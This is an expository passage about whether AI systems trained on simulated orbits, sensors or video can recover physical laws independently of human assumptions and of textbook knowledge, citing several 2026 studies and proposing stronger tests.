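Designers' choices can determine which law a system finds. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on simulated orbits and varied how many past positions each could use. When a network could use 100 positions, the researchers could read the shape of the orbit's ellipse, which is central to Kepler's account, almost perfectly from its representations. When a network could use only two, they could instead read the gravitational force, which is central to Newton's account,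 almost perfectly. The Kepler-like network made better long-range predictions. Neither network learned from text, but the researchers chose the setting that produced the Newton-like network, and they knew which quantities to look for.

Accurate prediction may not distinguish the right law from a wrong one. *When Can World Models Recover Physical Laws?* (Yuan and Liu, 2026) gives the example of an object circling a fixed centre. The pull towards the centre might weaken with the square of the distance or grow in proportion to the distance. If both laws give the same pull at the orbit's radius, they predict exactly the same circular motion, so a perfect recording of any length couldn't show which law is true.

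A different experiment can tell the two laws apart. If someone releases the object from rest at twice the radius, the inward pull is eight times as strong under the second law as under the first. In Yuan and Liu's example, the two predicted positions soon differ by about 0.138 units, and each measurement has a typical error of 0.1. A single release would identify the right law about 75% of the time, and the average of 12 releases would do so about 99% of the time. This is a good argument for letting a system act as well as watch, although a person could move the object instead.

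Yuan and Liu also point out that an uncalibrated sensor's readings may not be enough to determine the scale of what it measures. If all distances doubled and the sensor's sensitivity halved, the readings would stay the same. A system would then need a reference object of known size, which people would also normally supply.

Work on real video also relies on human assumptions. *Physics from Video* (2026) studies when a system can recover the parameters of a motion from raw, unlabeled video, but the researchers assume the general form of the equation. *Pixel2Phys* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that repeatedly proposes equations, tests them against visual data and refines them. If a language model proposes the equations in such a system, the result can't count as independent rediscovery, because the model has probably learned the same equations from textbooks.

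A stronger test would include worlds with unfamiliar laws. Researchers could simulate some worlds in which gravity weakens with the square of the distance and others in which it weakens with the cube, without telling the system's developers which is which. A system that found the inverse-square law in both kinds of world would be relying on something its developers had built in. If the system instead found the right law in each, the researchers could give it real measurements of a process that physicists don't yet understand, and check its predictions in new experiments.

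Rediscovering a true law wouldn't show that a system's errors were independent, because any competent system should find the same law. A better test would use physical questions that text-trained models from several developers all get wrong, and whose answers have been measured. If a system trained without text got most of these questions right, without making more mistakes on others, that would be better evidence of independence.
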